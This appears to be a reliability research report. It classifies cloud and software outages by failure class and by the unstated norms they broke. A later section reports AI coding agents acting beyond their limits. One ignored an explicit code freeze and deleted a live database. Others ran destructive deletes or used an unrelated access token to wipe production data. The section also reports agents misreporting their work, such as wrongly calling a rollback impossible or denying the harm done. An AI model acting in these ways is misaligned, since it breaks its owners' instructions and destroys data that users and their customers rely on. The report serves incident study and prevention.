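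Nine days after that outage, an interaction between two software versions disrupted Azure Front Door. Its control plane translates customers' settings into data for servers at more than 200 sites. Tiwari and colleagues explain that a sequence of settings changes across two control-plane versions produced data that was incompatible with those servers. Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025), a customer's summary of Microsoft's review, describes the customers' changes as valid. Microsoft takes two to three weeks to roll out new control-plane software, so old and new versions can run side by side for that long.

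The data then passed through a staged rollout. At each stage, a protection system checked that error rates and response times stayed within strict limits. Each server loaded the data, began using it and reported success. The crash came later, from a bug in the step that frees the memory holding old data. By then, the rollout had finished worldwide, and the protection system had saved the faulty configuration as the "last known good" version, which it uses for automatic rollback.

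The outage lasted more than eight hours, partly because the crashed servers had to rebuild their data. *Azure Front Door*, by Microsoft engineers Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), puts the rebuild at about four and a half hours. A stored copy on each server would have cut this to roughly one hour, but a defect in the recovery process had made the copies unusable.

The health checks passed because they ran before the faulty step, so the outage was also a delayed effect, and the coding sheet should allow a second class. The sheet should also record which version of a postmortem the coder used. InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) reported Microsoft's initial explanation that a software defect had let the change bypass validation. In the December account, the checks ran and passed. A coder would have marked the checks "absent" on the first account and "unable to see the fault" on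 the second.

Microsoft's most direct fix was to make servers finish all processing of new settings before they report success, which should reveal this kind of fault within 10 seconds at each stage. Every server now also has a separate process that tries new settings first and handles no customer traffic. In a January 2026 drill, engineers sent faulty settings to this process. It crashed, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customers noticed nothing. Microsoft also planned tests that cover changes across several control-plane versions, to catch the interaction itself before release.

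Microsoft also added stages and longer bake times, which raised the time for a setting to spread worldwide from 5–10 minutes to about 45. By March 2026, that had fallen to about 20 minutes. Customers still have to wait that long for every change, including urgent ones, whereas the separate process adds protection without a long wait.

Similar failures were still happening a year later. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an outage on 30 September 2026 that affected network gateways in at least 33 regions. When a temporary restriction on operating system updates expired, many paused updates resumed within a short time. The restarting gateways all requested their configuration from a shared service, and because an earlier change had slowed that service, the surge overwhelmed it.

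One day earlier, Microsoft had deployed an internal service in its Sweden Central region during peak hours. The deployment cleared the service's caches, and two defects made most of its remaining lookups skip the cache as well. Traffic to the system behind it rose to about 20 times the normal level. Servers there ran out of network connections and could no longer reach their database. An automated health check classed these healthy servers as faulty and kept restarting them, which left fewer to handle the load and made the outage much longer.

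### Which of these failures broke a norm

By the expert-objection test, most of these outages involved ordinary defects, though some also broke a norm.

The missing error handling in Google's June outage was an ordinary bug, but releasing the code without a feature flag probably also broke a norm. Every request to Google's cloud services passes through Service Control, so an operator would have had good reason to object to adding new code there without a flag. The failure on 19 May is some evidence that the norm existed before the outage, because it shows that another Google Cloud team was already using flags. It doesn't establish whether Service Control's engineers had the same rule, or whether anyone had written it down for them. After the outage, Google committed to enforcing flags, turned off by default, for all changes to critical programs. The next section covers a separate problem,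 which is that the policy data spread worldwide in seconds, without staging.

On the available evidence, the log-filled disks count as an ordinary defect. A careful operator might have checked how many days of disk space the new logging would leave, but Sillito and Kutomi record no sign that anyone on the team followed such a rule beforehand, so calling that check a norm would be hindsight.

The AWS race was an ordinary but subtle design defect. When Enactor B began its clean-up, plan 100 was obsolete and not yet in force at the main address. An operator who saw the deletion list at that moment would have approved it. Many people who delete things by hand check again just before they act, but AWS gives no evidence that its operators had a rule requiring this for DNS plans.

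Azure's outage of 29 October also came from ordinary defects. No operator would have objected to customers' valid settings going through the usual stages. Some might have objected to saving a configuration as "last known good" as soon as its rollout finished, before it had run for long. Others would have accepted this to keep the rollback version up to date, so it is unclear whether the practice broke an unstated norm.

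Azure Front Door had a smaller outage on 9 October that did break a norm. According to Tiwari and colleagues, the protection system had already blocked some incompatible data. Engineers then cleaned up the stuck data by hand, but the clean-up bypassed the protection, and the data spread and crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa. An operator would surely have objected if told that the clean-up would bypass a check that had just blocked the same data. Microsoft now sends clean-ups through the same stages and health checks as any other change.

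The gateway outage of September 2026 has the best evidence that the norm existed before the failure. Microsoft had designed these updates to roll out gradually, so its engineers already knew the rule. But when the restriction expired, the whole backlog of paused updates restarted suddenly. No one had to approve the restart, though anyone asked to do so could have pointed out that it broke the rule. Microsoft is now changing how paused updates resume so that they follow the usual stages.

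Clearing a busy service's caches at peak hours breaks a timing norm, and an operator who knew the service would probably have asked to wait until evening. Microsoft's published repairs for Sweden Central include a better health check, more cache capacity and limits on traffic, but none moves deployments that clear caches out of peak hours, so the rule may still be unwritten.

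## Failures that broke an unrecorded assumption

Microsoft's gateway updates had a gradual rollout, but the expired restriction undid it. Other production changes never go through a gradual rollout because they are changes to data, policy or permissions rather than software (an ungoverned route). A change can also break a limit, use or routine that others relied on but nobody had recorded (a hidden dependency). Or someone can apply a valid operation to the wrong environment, version or resource, or at the wrong time (a wrong target).

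### Ungoverned route

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019. The company's servers sit between websites and their visitors, and a program called the core proxy handles each request. One part of the proxy uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from a bot. A file lists the model's inputs, called features. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare immediately sends it to every machine so that bot detection keeps up with attackers.

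Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, describes four steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving database users explicit access to some underlying tables that they could already reach indirectly. This permissions change spread gradually across the database cluster.
2. The query that builds the feature file asks for the columns of a table by name but doesn't specify a database. Until then, it could see only one. On updated parts of the cluster, it also found the underlying copy of the table and listed those columns too. The query had relied on the narrower permissions, apparently without any record of this, so the step was a hidden dependency.
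3. The list more than doubled in length, and the resulting file went to every machine without a canary or stages. This was the ungoverned route.
4. The proxy reserves memory for at most 200 features, and the new file exceeded that limit. The code checked the limit but didn't handle the error, so the newer version of the proxy crashed. Cloudflare normally used about 60 features, so the faulty code had probably never run in production, which makes it an unexercised path.

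Doubling 60 features would give only about 120, so the published numbers don't quite fit together, and Prince doesn't explain the gap.

The permissions change was rolled out in stages, which limited how much of the database changed at once but did not limit how much of the network could fail. Suppose a tenth of the cluster has the new permissions and each build of the file runs on a random part of the cluster. A tenth of the files will be faulty, and each faulty file will go to the whole network. With 12 builds an hour, the chance of at least one faulty file in the first hour is 1 − 0.9¹², or about 72%.

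The gradual rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. Good and bad files alternated, so the network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal error. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's separately hosted status page coincidentally failed at the same time. They were not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37. By 14:30, they had stopped new builds, inserted an old file by hand and restarted the proxy. Customers on the older proxy version saw no errors, but all their requests got a bot score of zero, so rules meant to block bots could block real visitors.

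Seventeen days later, Cloudflare had another outage with a similar cause. Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers were trying to protect customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. They raised the amount of each request that the firewall holds in memory for inspection from 128 KB to 1 MB, and rolled out the change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then, so the engineers turned it off through the global configuration system, which updates every server within seconds.

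The off switch worked by skipping a rule, and no one had used it on a rule of that type before. A years-old bug in the older proxy then made requests fail. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

So the engineers rolled out the urgent change slowly but sent the one that could have waited everywhere at once. They followed the written procedure for the off switch, so a reviewer comparing their actions with the document would have found nothing wrong. But the global configuration system was already under review because of the November outage, and an operator who remembered that outage would have had good reason to object to using the system just to turn off an idle tool. The December change therefore probably broke an unwritten norm.

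It is harder to say that anyone broke an unstated norm in November. An operator would have objected only if they knew about both the permissions change and the query, and there is no sign that anyone did. The danger of fast worldwide rollouts was already well known. According to Willison's *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, a faulty firewall rule went out worldwide that day, skipping most of Cloudflare's gradual rollout so that the company could respond quickly to new vulnerabilities. Sillito and Kutomi, whose public sample appears to include the same outage, quote the company's report that customers "have come to love this high speed configurability". Cloudflare had therefore chosen speed with some knowledge of the risk, so a coder shouldn't record "roll out settings in stages" as an unstated rule.

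Before the two outages, Cloudflare sent new software first to employees, then to free customers and then to growing shares of the rest, but a new setting reached 90% of servers within seconds. After the outages, it concluded that near-instant deployment is "rarely necessary". Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) is more sympathetic to the original choice of fast deployment, because waiting to block a vulnerability is also risky. That argument applies to the larger memory limit but hardly to the testing tool. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had moved most internal settings to staged rollout, and its systems now keep using the last good file if they can't read a new one.

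An older example is CrowdStrike's outage of 19 July 2024, which crashed customers' own computers. The company's security software, the Falcon sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of Windows, so a fault there can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike sends out rules for detecting new attacks as data files, separately from new versions of the sensor. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a template for one family of rules, which defined 21 fields when the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.

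The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule built on the template had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read one. The 12 automated test cases also used a wildcard there. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a specific value in that field. The validator compared the rule with the template's definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it. On customers' machines, the sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

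TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024) quotes the company as saying it released the file because it had tested the template in March, trusted the validator and had already deployed several such rules successfully. Those earlier successes provided no evidence about the 21st field.

CrowdStrike fixed the mismatch, and its build tools now check that the two numbers agree. The sensor also checks the length of the list before reading from it. New tests put a specific value in every field, and the company tests each new rule before release instead of only the first one built on a template. It now releases rules in stages, waiting at each stage to watch for problems, and customers can choose when and where to receive them. The length check alone would have prevented these crashes, but staging would have limited the damage even from a fault nobody had thought to check for.

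It is unclear from the report whether anyone at CrowdStrike had asked for staging before the outage, but the norm was known elsewhere. Four years earlier, Sillito and Kutomi had observed that configuration changes are as risky as code changes but are often tested and deployed less carefully.

### Hidden dependency

A hidden dependency can be as simple as one person's habit. In one case from Sillito and Kutomi's interviews, a colleague cleaned up old application versions by hand until he left the team. Every installation was the same before and after he left. If each version took 2 GB, a server had 60 GB free and the team installed one version a week, the disk would fill about seven months after he left.

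By then, few people would connect the two events. The responders first suspected DNS trouble and suspicious traffic, and checked the disk only later. Deleting the old versions and restarting the service took hours. Sillito and Kutomi list this incident under exceeded limits, not deployments, so a researcher who searched only for outages caused by changes would miss it.

The norm was to delete the old version after each installation. The former colleague knew this and would presumably have asked who was now running the script. The best time to ask was at the handover, because later installations would not have looked unusual to anyone else. If the installation program had done the clean-up, no one would have had to remember it.

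In the same study, a configuration change altered the format of one job's output and broke another job that read it. The log-retention change also involved a hidden dependency of this kind.

On 8 January 2026, a change to 1.1.1.1, Cloudflare's public service for looking up internet addresses, broke a dependency in computers that the company didn't own (Neuteboom, 2026, *What came first*). An answer from the service often contains an alias as well as an address. For example, one record may give cdn.example.com as the real name behind www.example.com, and a second may give the address of cdn.example.com. To save memory, engineers had changed the code that combines these records, which put the alias last in some answers.

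Most software reads all the records in an answer before using them, so their order doesn't matter. A common function in glibc, a basic Linux library, goes through the records once from the top. It looks for www.example.com first, so it skips the address, which is listed under cdn.example.com. It then reaches the alias and starts looking for cdn.example.com, but no records are left, so it treats the answer as empty. The effect was worse on three models of Cisco network switch, which kept restarting.

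The relevant standard, from 1987, says that aliases "possibly preface" the address, which leaves it unclear whether they must come first. Cloudflare's original code put them first, but because the wording was ambiguous, nobody wrote a test to keep them there. The new version spent four weeks in the testing environment, then took almost 18 hours to reach 90% of servers. Cloudflare declared an incident 39 minutes later.

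Neuteboom doesn't explain why the rollout missed the fault. It was probably because 1.1.1.1 was still returning the right records without errors, and the failures happened in the software that received them. In that case, a slower rollout would have helped only if someone had also been testing with glibc.

This case is unclear under the expert-objection test. An engineer who had worked on glibc might have objected to the new order, but an equally experienced engineer could reasonably have approved it, citing the standard. Cloudflare restored the old order and drafted an amendment to the standard that would require it.

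### Wrong target

An operation can be correct in every detail except for what it acts on. One of Sillito and Kutomi's interviewees described an accidental deployment of configurations that were 12 months old, which made several services that depended on them fail. Presumably the files had been valid a year earlier, so a check of syntax or permitted values could easily have passed them, but anyone who had noticed their date would have stopped the deployment. An alert went off promptly, and the responders found the recent deployment by looking at what the failing services had in common. The services recovered within about an hour of the responders rolling it back and clearing the caches.

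GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes one such failure in detail. GitLab hosts software projects, and its website then ran on one main database, with a second server as a standby copy. Late that evening, heavy load caused the standby to fall so far behind that it could no longer catch up. Engineers had to empty its data directory and copy everything again from the main server. After they emptied it, the copying program appeared to hang without any useful message.

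One engineer thought the earlier attempts might have left files behind and decided to empty the directory again. The engineer ran the command on the main server by mistake and stopped it within a second or two, but it had already deleted about 300 GB.

The copying program had probably been working normally. Another engineer, who wasn't there, later explained that it waits silently until the main server starts sending data. Neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's manual made this clear. One norm involved was to check which server you are on before deleting anything, and the engineer who ran the deletion surely knew it and believed they were following it. The other norm, to leave the copying program alone while it waits, was unstated, and knowing it would have removed the reason for the deletion.

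The nightly backups had also been failing, because the backup program was the wrong version for the database. The mail server rejected the program's warning emails, and nobody was responsible for testing the backups, so nobody noticed. GitLab recovered using a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier for a different test. Copying it back took around 18 hours, and the company permanently lost changes made after that copy, including at least 5,000 projects and 700 user accounts. It later changed the command prompt on each server to make the servers easier to tell apart, and made someone responsible for protecting data.

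Eight years later, Cloudflare engineers installed new keys in the wrong environment. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes a routine replacement of the keys that R2, the company's file storage service, uses to reach its stored data. The engineers were supposed to create new keys, give them to R2 and then delete the old ones. At 20:19 UTC, they ran the commands to install the new keys but left out the option that selects the production environment, so the commands succeeded in a default environment instead. At 20:37, the engineers deleted the old keys, which production still needed.

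The deletion took time to spread, so R2's availability metrics stayed normal for another hour. Then all writes failed, along with about 35% of reads. While trying to repair the service, the engineers installed another set of keys and left out the same option. The outage lasted 67 minutes.

The evidence of an unstated norm is unusually direct in this case. Jones writes that having at least two people validate the process had been "an implicit standard", which Cloudflare added to its written procedures only afterwards. But he doesn't say whether a second person checked the commands that evening. If one did, the norm was followed and the error still got through. A more reliable safeguard, which Cloudflare also adopted, is to confirm from the storage system's logs that production is using the new key before deleting the old one.

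Six weeks earlier, an employee responding to a report about a phishing site on R2 had disabled the entire R2 Gateway instead of just that site. All R2 customers' requests pass through the gateway. Cloudflare (2025) attributes this partly to the tool the employee was using, which didn't identify accounts belonging to the company's own teams and so allowed the action. The usual tool for reversing the shutdown depended on R2, so it had stopped working too. An operator who saw the name of the service beforehand would have objected. Cloudflare has since blocked such actions against its own accounts and planned to require a second person's approval for others.

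Automation can repeat a mistake many times. Some Cloudflare customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and staff used to remove these by hand when a customer asked. Engineers wrote a task to automate the removals as part of the reliability programme that followed the 2025 outages. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task was supposed to request the blocks awaiting deletion, but it sent the right flag without a value. The server treated the empty value as a missing flag and returned every block.

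The task began deleting the blocks, and about 1,100 of the 4,306 had disappeared from the internet by the time an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Restoring them all took until late that evening. Reviewers and testers had concentrated on what happens when a customer removes a block, and the tests didn't cover the task running on its own. The test data also wasn't realistic enough to reveal the problem.

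The missing value was an ordinary bug, and an experienced operator could have missed it when reading that line of code. The same operator would have objected at once to the list of blocks the task was about to delete, because it included every customer's blocks. For automated deletions, a researcher applying the expert-objection test should therefore show the operator the list of targets as well as the code. Cloudflare's planned fix uses a simpler signal, stopping the process if deletions are too fast or too widespread.

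In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein (2026) argues that clean-up is always dangerous because people are rarely certain that something is no longer in use. Leaving something in place feels safer but also has risks, as the team whose disks filled up discovered.

### Outages in more than one class

One outage can belong to several of the six classes. A practical rule is to assign it to each class whose condition, if removed alone, would have prevented or greatly reduced the outage. Cloudflare's November outage belongs to three classes under this rule, because naming the database in the query would have prevented the duplicates, rolling out the file in stages would have confined the crash to a few machines, and handling the error would have kept the proxy running.

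The CrowdStrike outage and the Google Cloud outage of June 2025 each combine an ungoverned route with an unexercised path. The full disks combine a hidden dependency with a delayed effect. Cloudflare's deletion of address blocks was mainly a case of a wrong target, but it also involved an ungoverned route, because changes to Cloudflare's address database took effect across the network immediately.

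Because of these overlaps, coders should answer yes or no for each class separately. Researchers should then report how many outages fall into each class and expect the percentages to add up to more than 100. Coders should also watch for the same outage described in different ways. For instance, GitLab's deletion appears to be one of the anonymous public cases in Sillito and Kutomi's study.

The table gives one example of each class.

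| Class and example | Check that was blind or absent | Norm broken | Earliest point at which a person could have objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexercised path: Google Cloud, June 2025 | Staged rollout: the new code never ran | Put new code in a critical program behind a feature flag (probable) | Before the release, two weeks before the outage |
| Delayed effect: disks filled by extra logging | Tests: they ended before the disks could fill | None shown; an ordinary defect | At code review, by asking how fast the logs would grow |
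| Interaction: AWS's heartbeat example | Tests of each version alone | Make every server tolerate a longer gap before slowing the signal (operators might disagree) | When planning the rollout |
| Ungoverned route: Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | Staged rollout: absent | Send settings that can wait through the gradual system (probable) | When choosing how to turn off the testing tool |
| Hidden dependency: the clean-up script | Checks on each installation: none covered the old versions (inferred) | Delete the previous version after each installation | When the colleague left the team |
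| Wrong target: Cloudflare, 21 March 2025 | Availability metrics: normal for an hour after the deletion | Have two people validate each step (unwritten then; possibly broken) | When the commands left out the production option, 18 minutes before the deletion |

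## Production incidents in which agents made the change

People or fixed programs made the changes behind the outages described so far. Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents reportedly deleted production systems in four well-documented incidents, and in a fifth an engineer acted on an AI tool's bad advice. For three of the five incidents, the detailed accounts come from the people who lost data. The other two happened at Amazon, which disputes the press reports.

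### Three deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using Replit's coding agent to build an app for SaaStr, a software business community he founded. Over nine days, he described what he wanted, and the agent wrote and ran the code with direct access to the app's database. Lemkin assumed that the draft and live versions of the app used separate databases, but according to SaaStr, they shared one.

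Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told Replit's agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to change anything. The freeze existed only in those messages because Replit had no way to enforce it. After some queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data anyway.

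Nobody disputes the deletion, which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called unacceptable. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Replit now gives each published app its own production database, which the agent reads through a read-only copy.

The agent ignored an explicit instruction to freeze changes, rather than an unwritten rule. But Replit had already broken a well-known norm by not keeping development work away from live data. With separate databases, the agent would still have ignored the freeze but would have deleted only test records.

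The second case began on 26 February 2026, when Alexey Grigorev was moving a small website to AWS with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They used Terraform, a tool that builds infrastructure from a written description and lists what it has built in a "state file". Grigorev already used Terraform to run DataTalks.Club, a platform for data courses. He added the new site to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude advised him to keep them apart. He describes what followed in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*:

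1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform found no record of any existing infrastructure and began building all of it again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He asked the agent to work out which resources were duplicates so that it could delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer.
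3. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
4. The agent announced that it would run "terraform destroy", which deletes everything in the state file, because this was "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates individually. Grigorev found that logical and let it continue.

The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work, with 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS support found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

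The agent had enough access to delete all of this, and the database had no deletion protection. Terraform ran with automatic approval, so nobody had to confirm the list of resources to be destroyed. Experienced Terraform users read that list before they destroy anything, and here it would have included the course platform. Grigorev takes the blame for delegating this step. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop, while Tom's Hardware presents it as a case of improper supervision.

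The third company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates its loss of production data to 24 April 2026. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.

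The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It used an access token that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it gave access to the whole account. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds and also erased the backups.

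Railway's dashboard would have held the deletion for 48 hours, but its API carried it out immediately without asking for confirmation. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the next day helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered all the data.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the permissions on Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane writes that they could not. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the creation process didn't make this option obvious. Crane blames Railway's design more than the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent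 that deleted company's entire database* reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement by the time the data was recovered.

The unwritten norm was to use a credential only for its intended purpose. An operator would also have asked before deleting anything the task didn't mention. The agent did have a written rule against destructive or irreversible commands, but the wording Crane quotes refers to commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a storage volume violates the rule's obvious intent, though not its literal wording.

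### Amazon's disputed outages

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, the AWS service that shows customers their spending, failed in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report on the outage, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Neither Amazon nor the Financial Times has published the exact task Kiro was given.

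AWS treated AI tools as extensions of the engineers running them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. One senior employee described at least two production outages as "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervening. The second outage reportedly involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer.

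Amazon calls the December event "extremely limited" and says it received no customer inquiries about it. It blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. In statements quoted by The Decoder, Amazon also says that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. After the event, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

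Amazon told the Financial Times that the second outage did not affect any customer-facing AWS service, and the company's own post calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if only an internal system failed.

If the press account is right, the norm was probably to repair a live environment in place, or to build and test its replacement before deleting it. Deleting first is normal for a disposable test environment, but an operator who knew that customers were using this one would have objected.

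Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). One was a six-hour outage in which shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts. Fortune reported that Amazon at the time attributed this outage to a software deployment.

Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note for an internal Amazon meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes". The note listed new uses of AI without established safeguards as a contributing factor. Someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

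In its reply, Amazon says that the incidents were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon considers the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let one team's error spread further than it should have. Amazon doesn't say which outage this was, what the engineer was trying to do or which checks the change went through. It also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools, although NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" with two reviews per change on 335 critical systems.

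The distinction between writing bad code and giving bad advice matters for classification because a person made this change, although Last Week in AWS, a newsletter critical of the company, mocks that distinction. But the bad advice probably came from missing local knowledge. An engineer who had recently worked on the system might have known that the wiki page was out of date, and the tool had no such experience.

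### Separating an agent's error from a permissions error

Amazon's argument that a person could have made the same mistake is true of almost any deletion. It establishes that the permissions allowed the damage, but not how likely a person was to cause it. An incident can involve both overly broad permissions and poor judgment by the agent. At PocketOS, a token limited to web domains would have prevented the deletion, and so would an agent that stopped and reported the credential mismatch.

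For Kiro, the most useful evidence would be the task it was given and the full log of its commands. If the engineer asked for the environment to be rebuilt, the error was mainly human. If the engineer asked for a small repair and Kiro decided to delete everything, Kiro made a poor choice, whatever its permissions. The log would also show whether Kiro asked for authorisation. If it did, we would need to know what the engineer saw before agreeing.

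Investigators would then compare the permissions the engineer had with those AWS intended. If the intended role could not delete the environment, correcting the engineer's permissions would have prevented this outage, which would support Amazon's explanation. If the intended role allowed deletion, the misconfiguration explains very little.

Neither comparison shows whether agents misuse broad permissions more often than people do. That would require counting the similar jobs each has done. Suppose, using invented numbers, that engineers with the same role had made 1,000 comparable repairs without deleting an environment, while Kiro had made 20 and deleted one environment. If every repair carried the same risk, the chance that the single deletion was among Kiro's 20 repairs would be 20/1,020, or about 2%. This would be moderate evidence that the agent is riskier, but weaker if investigators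 started counting only because of the deletion. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but its posts include no counts.

An agent's explanation of an incident is poor evidence. PocketOS's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and Replit's agent described itself as panicking, but both explanations were text generated when someone asked for a reason. Replit's agent was also wrong about the rollback. In controlled reruns of reported incidents by Wang and colleagues, the final message of a current model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

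According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

### The ROGUE-AI catalogue

Wang and colleagues found the television case while compiling the catalogue for ROGUE-AI, their project for testing reports of agent incidents (November 2026). They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and used AI agents to compare each with the most detailed source available. This led to corrections in 76 records, usually to a number, date or model name. Of the 244 incidents they could verify, 199 were eligible for the study because an action the agent chose caused the harm and reproducing it would not require training a model.

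Only 72 of the 199 cases caused harm in actual use. Another 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, 28 came from companies' own tests of their models, and 10 were attack campaigns. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72 harmful cases. The table lists the most common root causes among all 72.

| Label | The agent's action did harm because it... | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
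| Wrong target | acted on the wrong environment, database, path, recipient, account, amount or unit | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | took a high-impact action without the confirmation or limit that people would normally require | 21 |
| Goal overreach | pursued its goal outside its assigned scope, for example by tampering with tests | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | broke an explicit rule from its user or owner, such as a code freeze | 7 |

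"Wrong target" closely matches the failure class of the same name. "Unchecked authority" describes a missing safeguard, so it could occur with any of the six classes.

Each incident gets one label. If several causes fit, the labeler picks the one closest to the agent's decision, and uses "unchecked authority" only when nothing else applies. The DataTalks.Club incident is therefore labeled as a wrong target, even though Terraform also ran without confirmation. This rule undercounts missing checks, so we can't use the totals to judge whether agents or permissions are more often at fault.

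Two small language models labeled the incidents, and a third decided the cases where their labels differed. One of the researchers read 30 incidents and agreed with the assigned root cause in all of them. But when the third model relabeled the 72 incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it gave the same root cause for only 55. Since the other 17 labels changed, the difference between 23 and 21 means little.

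The catalogue is also biased towards incidents that people write about, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Data loss accounts for 32 of the 72, perhaps because people are more likely to write about a deleted database than a report that runs slightly wrong for a month. Eligible incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Agents may have become more dangerous, but companies also use them more and journalists look harder for their mistakes. These explanations can't be separated without a count of what agents did safely, which the catalogue lacks.

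Its coverage is also uneven, with coding agents accounting for 67 of the 199 eligible incidents and cloud operations agents for just two. Some of its most prominent cases from the second half of 2026 have little to do with routine operations, because the agents entered systems they were not responsible for maintaining. In July, hundreds of agents in an OpenAI security evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals.

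### Did any of these changes pass every check?

Strictly, this report is about changes that pass every check but break an unstated norm. The table sorts the five incidents by what allowed the change, what was missing, and whether anyone had given an instruction against it.

| Incident | What allowed the change | What was missing or not used | Instruction against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Direct database access | Separate databases; an enforceable freeze | Yes, repeated eleven times |
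| Kiro (press account) | The engineer's permissions | A second person's approval | None reported |
| DataTalks.Club | Grigorev's access and his tacit agreement | A review of the resources to delete; deletion protection | To delete only the duplicates |
| PocketOS | A valid token | Confirmation; a delay; a narrower token | A rule about destructive git commands |
| Amazon's retail site | Unknown | A limit on how far one team's error could spread (inferred) | None reported |

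None of the five incidents is clearly a case of an agent's change passing every check yet breaking an unstated norm. Replit's agent ignored an instruction, and the three other agent-made changes went through few or no checks. In the retail case, a person made the change, and too little is public to classify it with confidence. DataTalks.Club comes closest, because Grigorev was knowledgeable, saw the agent's plan, thought it reasonable and let it go ahead. But he had seen only the name of the command, and a routine review of its targets would have exposed the mistake.

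Of the catalogue's 72 incidents, 28 are labeled either "unchecked authority" or "instruction disregard". None of these fits the strict definition, because the first label means the incident lacked a check and the second means the agent broke an explicit rule. Some of the 23 wrong-target incidents may fit, but that label doesn't record which checks the action went through.

This doesn't show that such failures are rare. A deletion is sudden, and people can usually trace it to one command in one session. The harm from the log-retention change would surface weeks later, and investigators might never mention an agent. Organisations with thorough checks may also publish less about these incidents. The detailed accounts here come from Lemkin, Grigorev and a small company, while Amazon, which has far more checks, published a few paragraphs.

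One smaller incident in the catalogue does fit the pattern, although it happened on a personal computer. A user reported that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, had destroyed documents while reorganising them. The agent copied the files and then deleted the originals, which is normally a safe order. But the computer had moved the contents to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and left empty placeholders on the disk, which the agent copied instead. Comparing the copies with the originals would not have exposed the problem, because both were empty. Someone who had lost files this way before would have known to download them first.

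## Which failure classes agents are prone to

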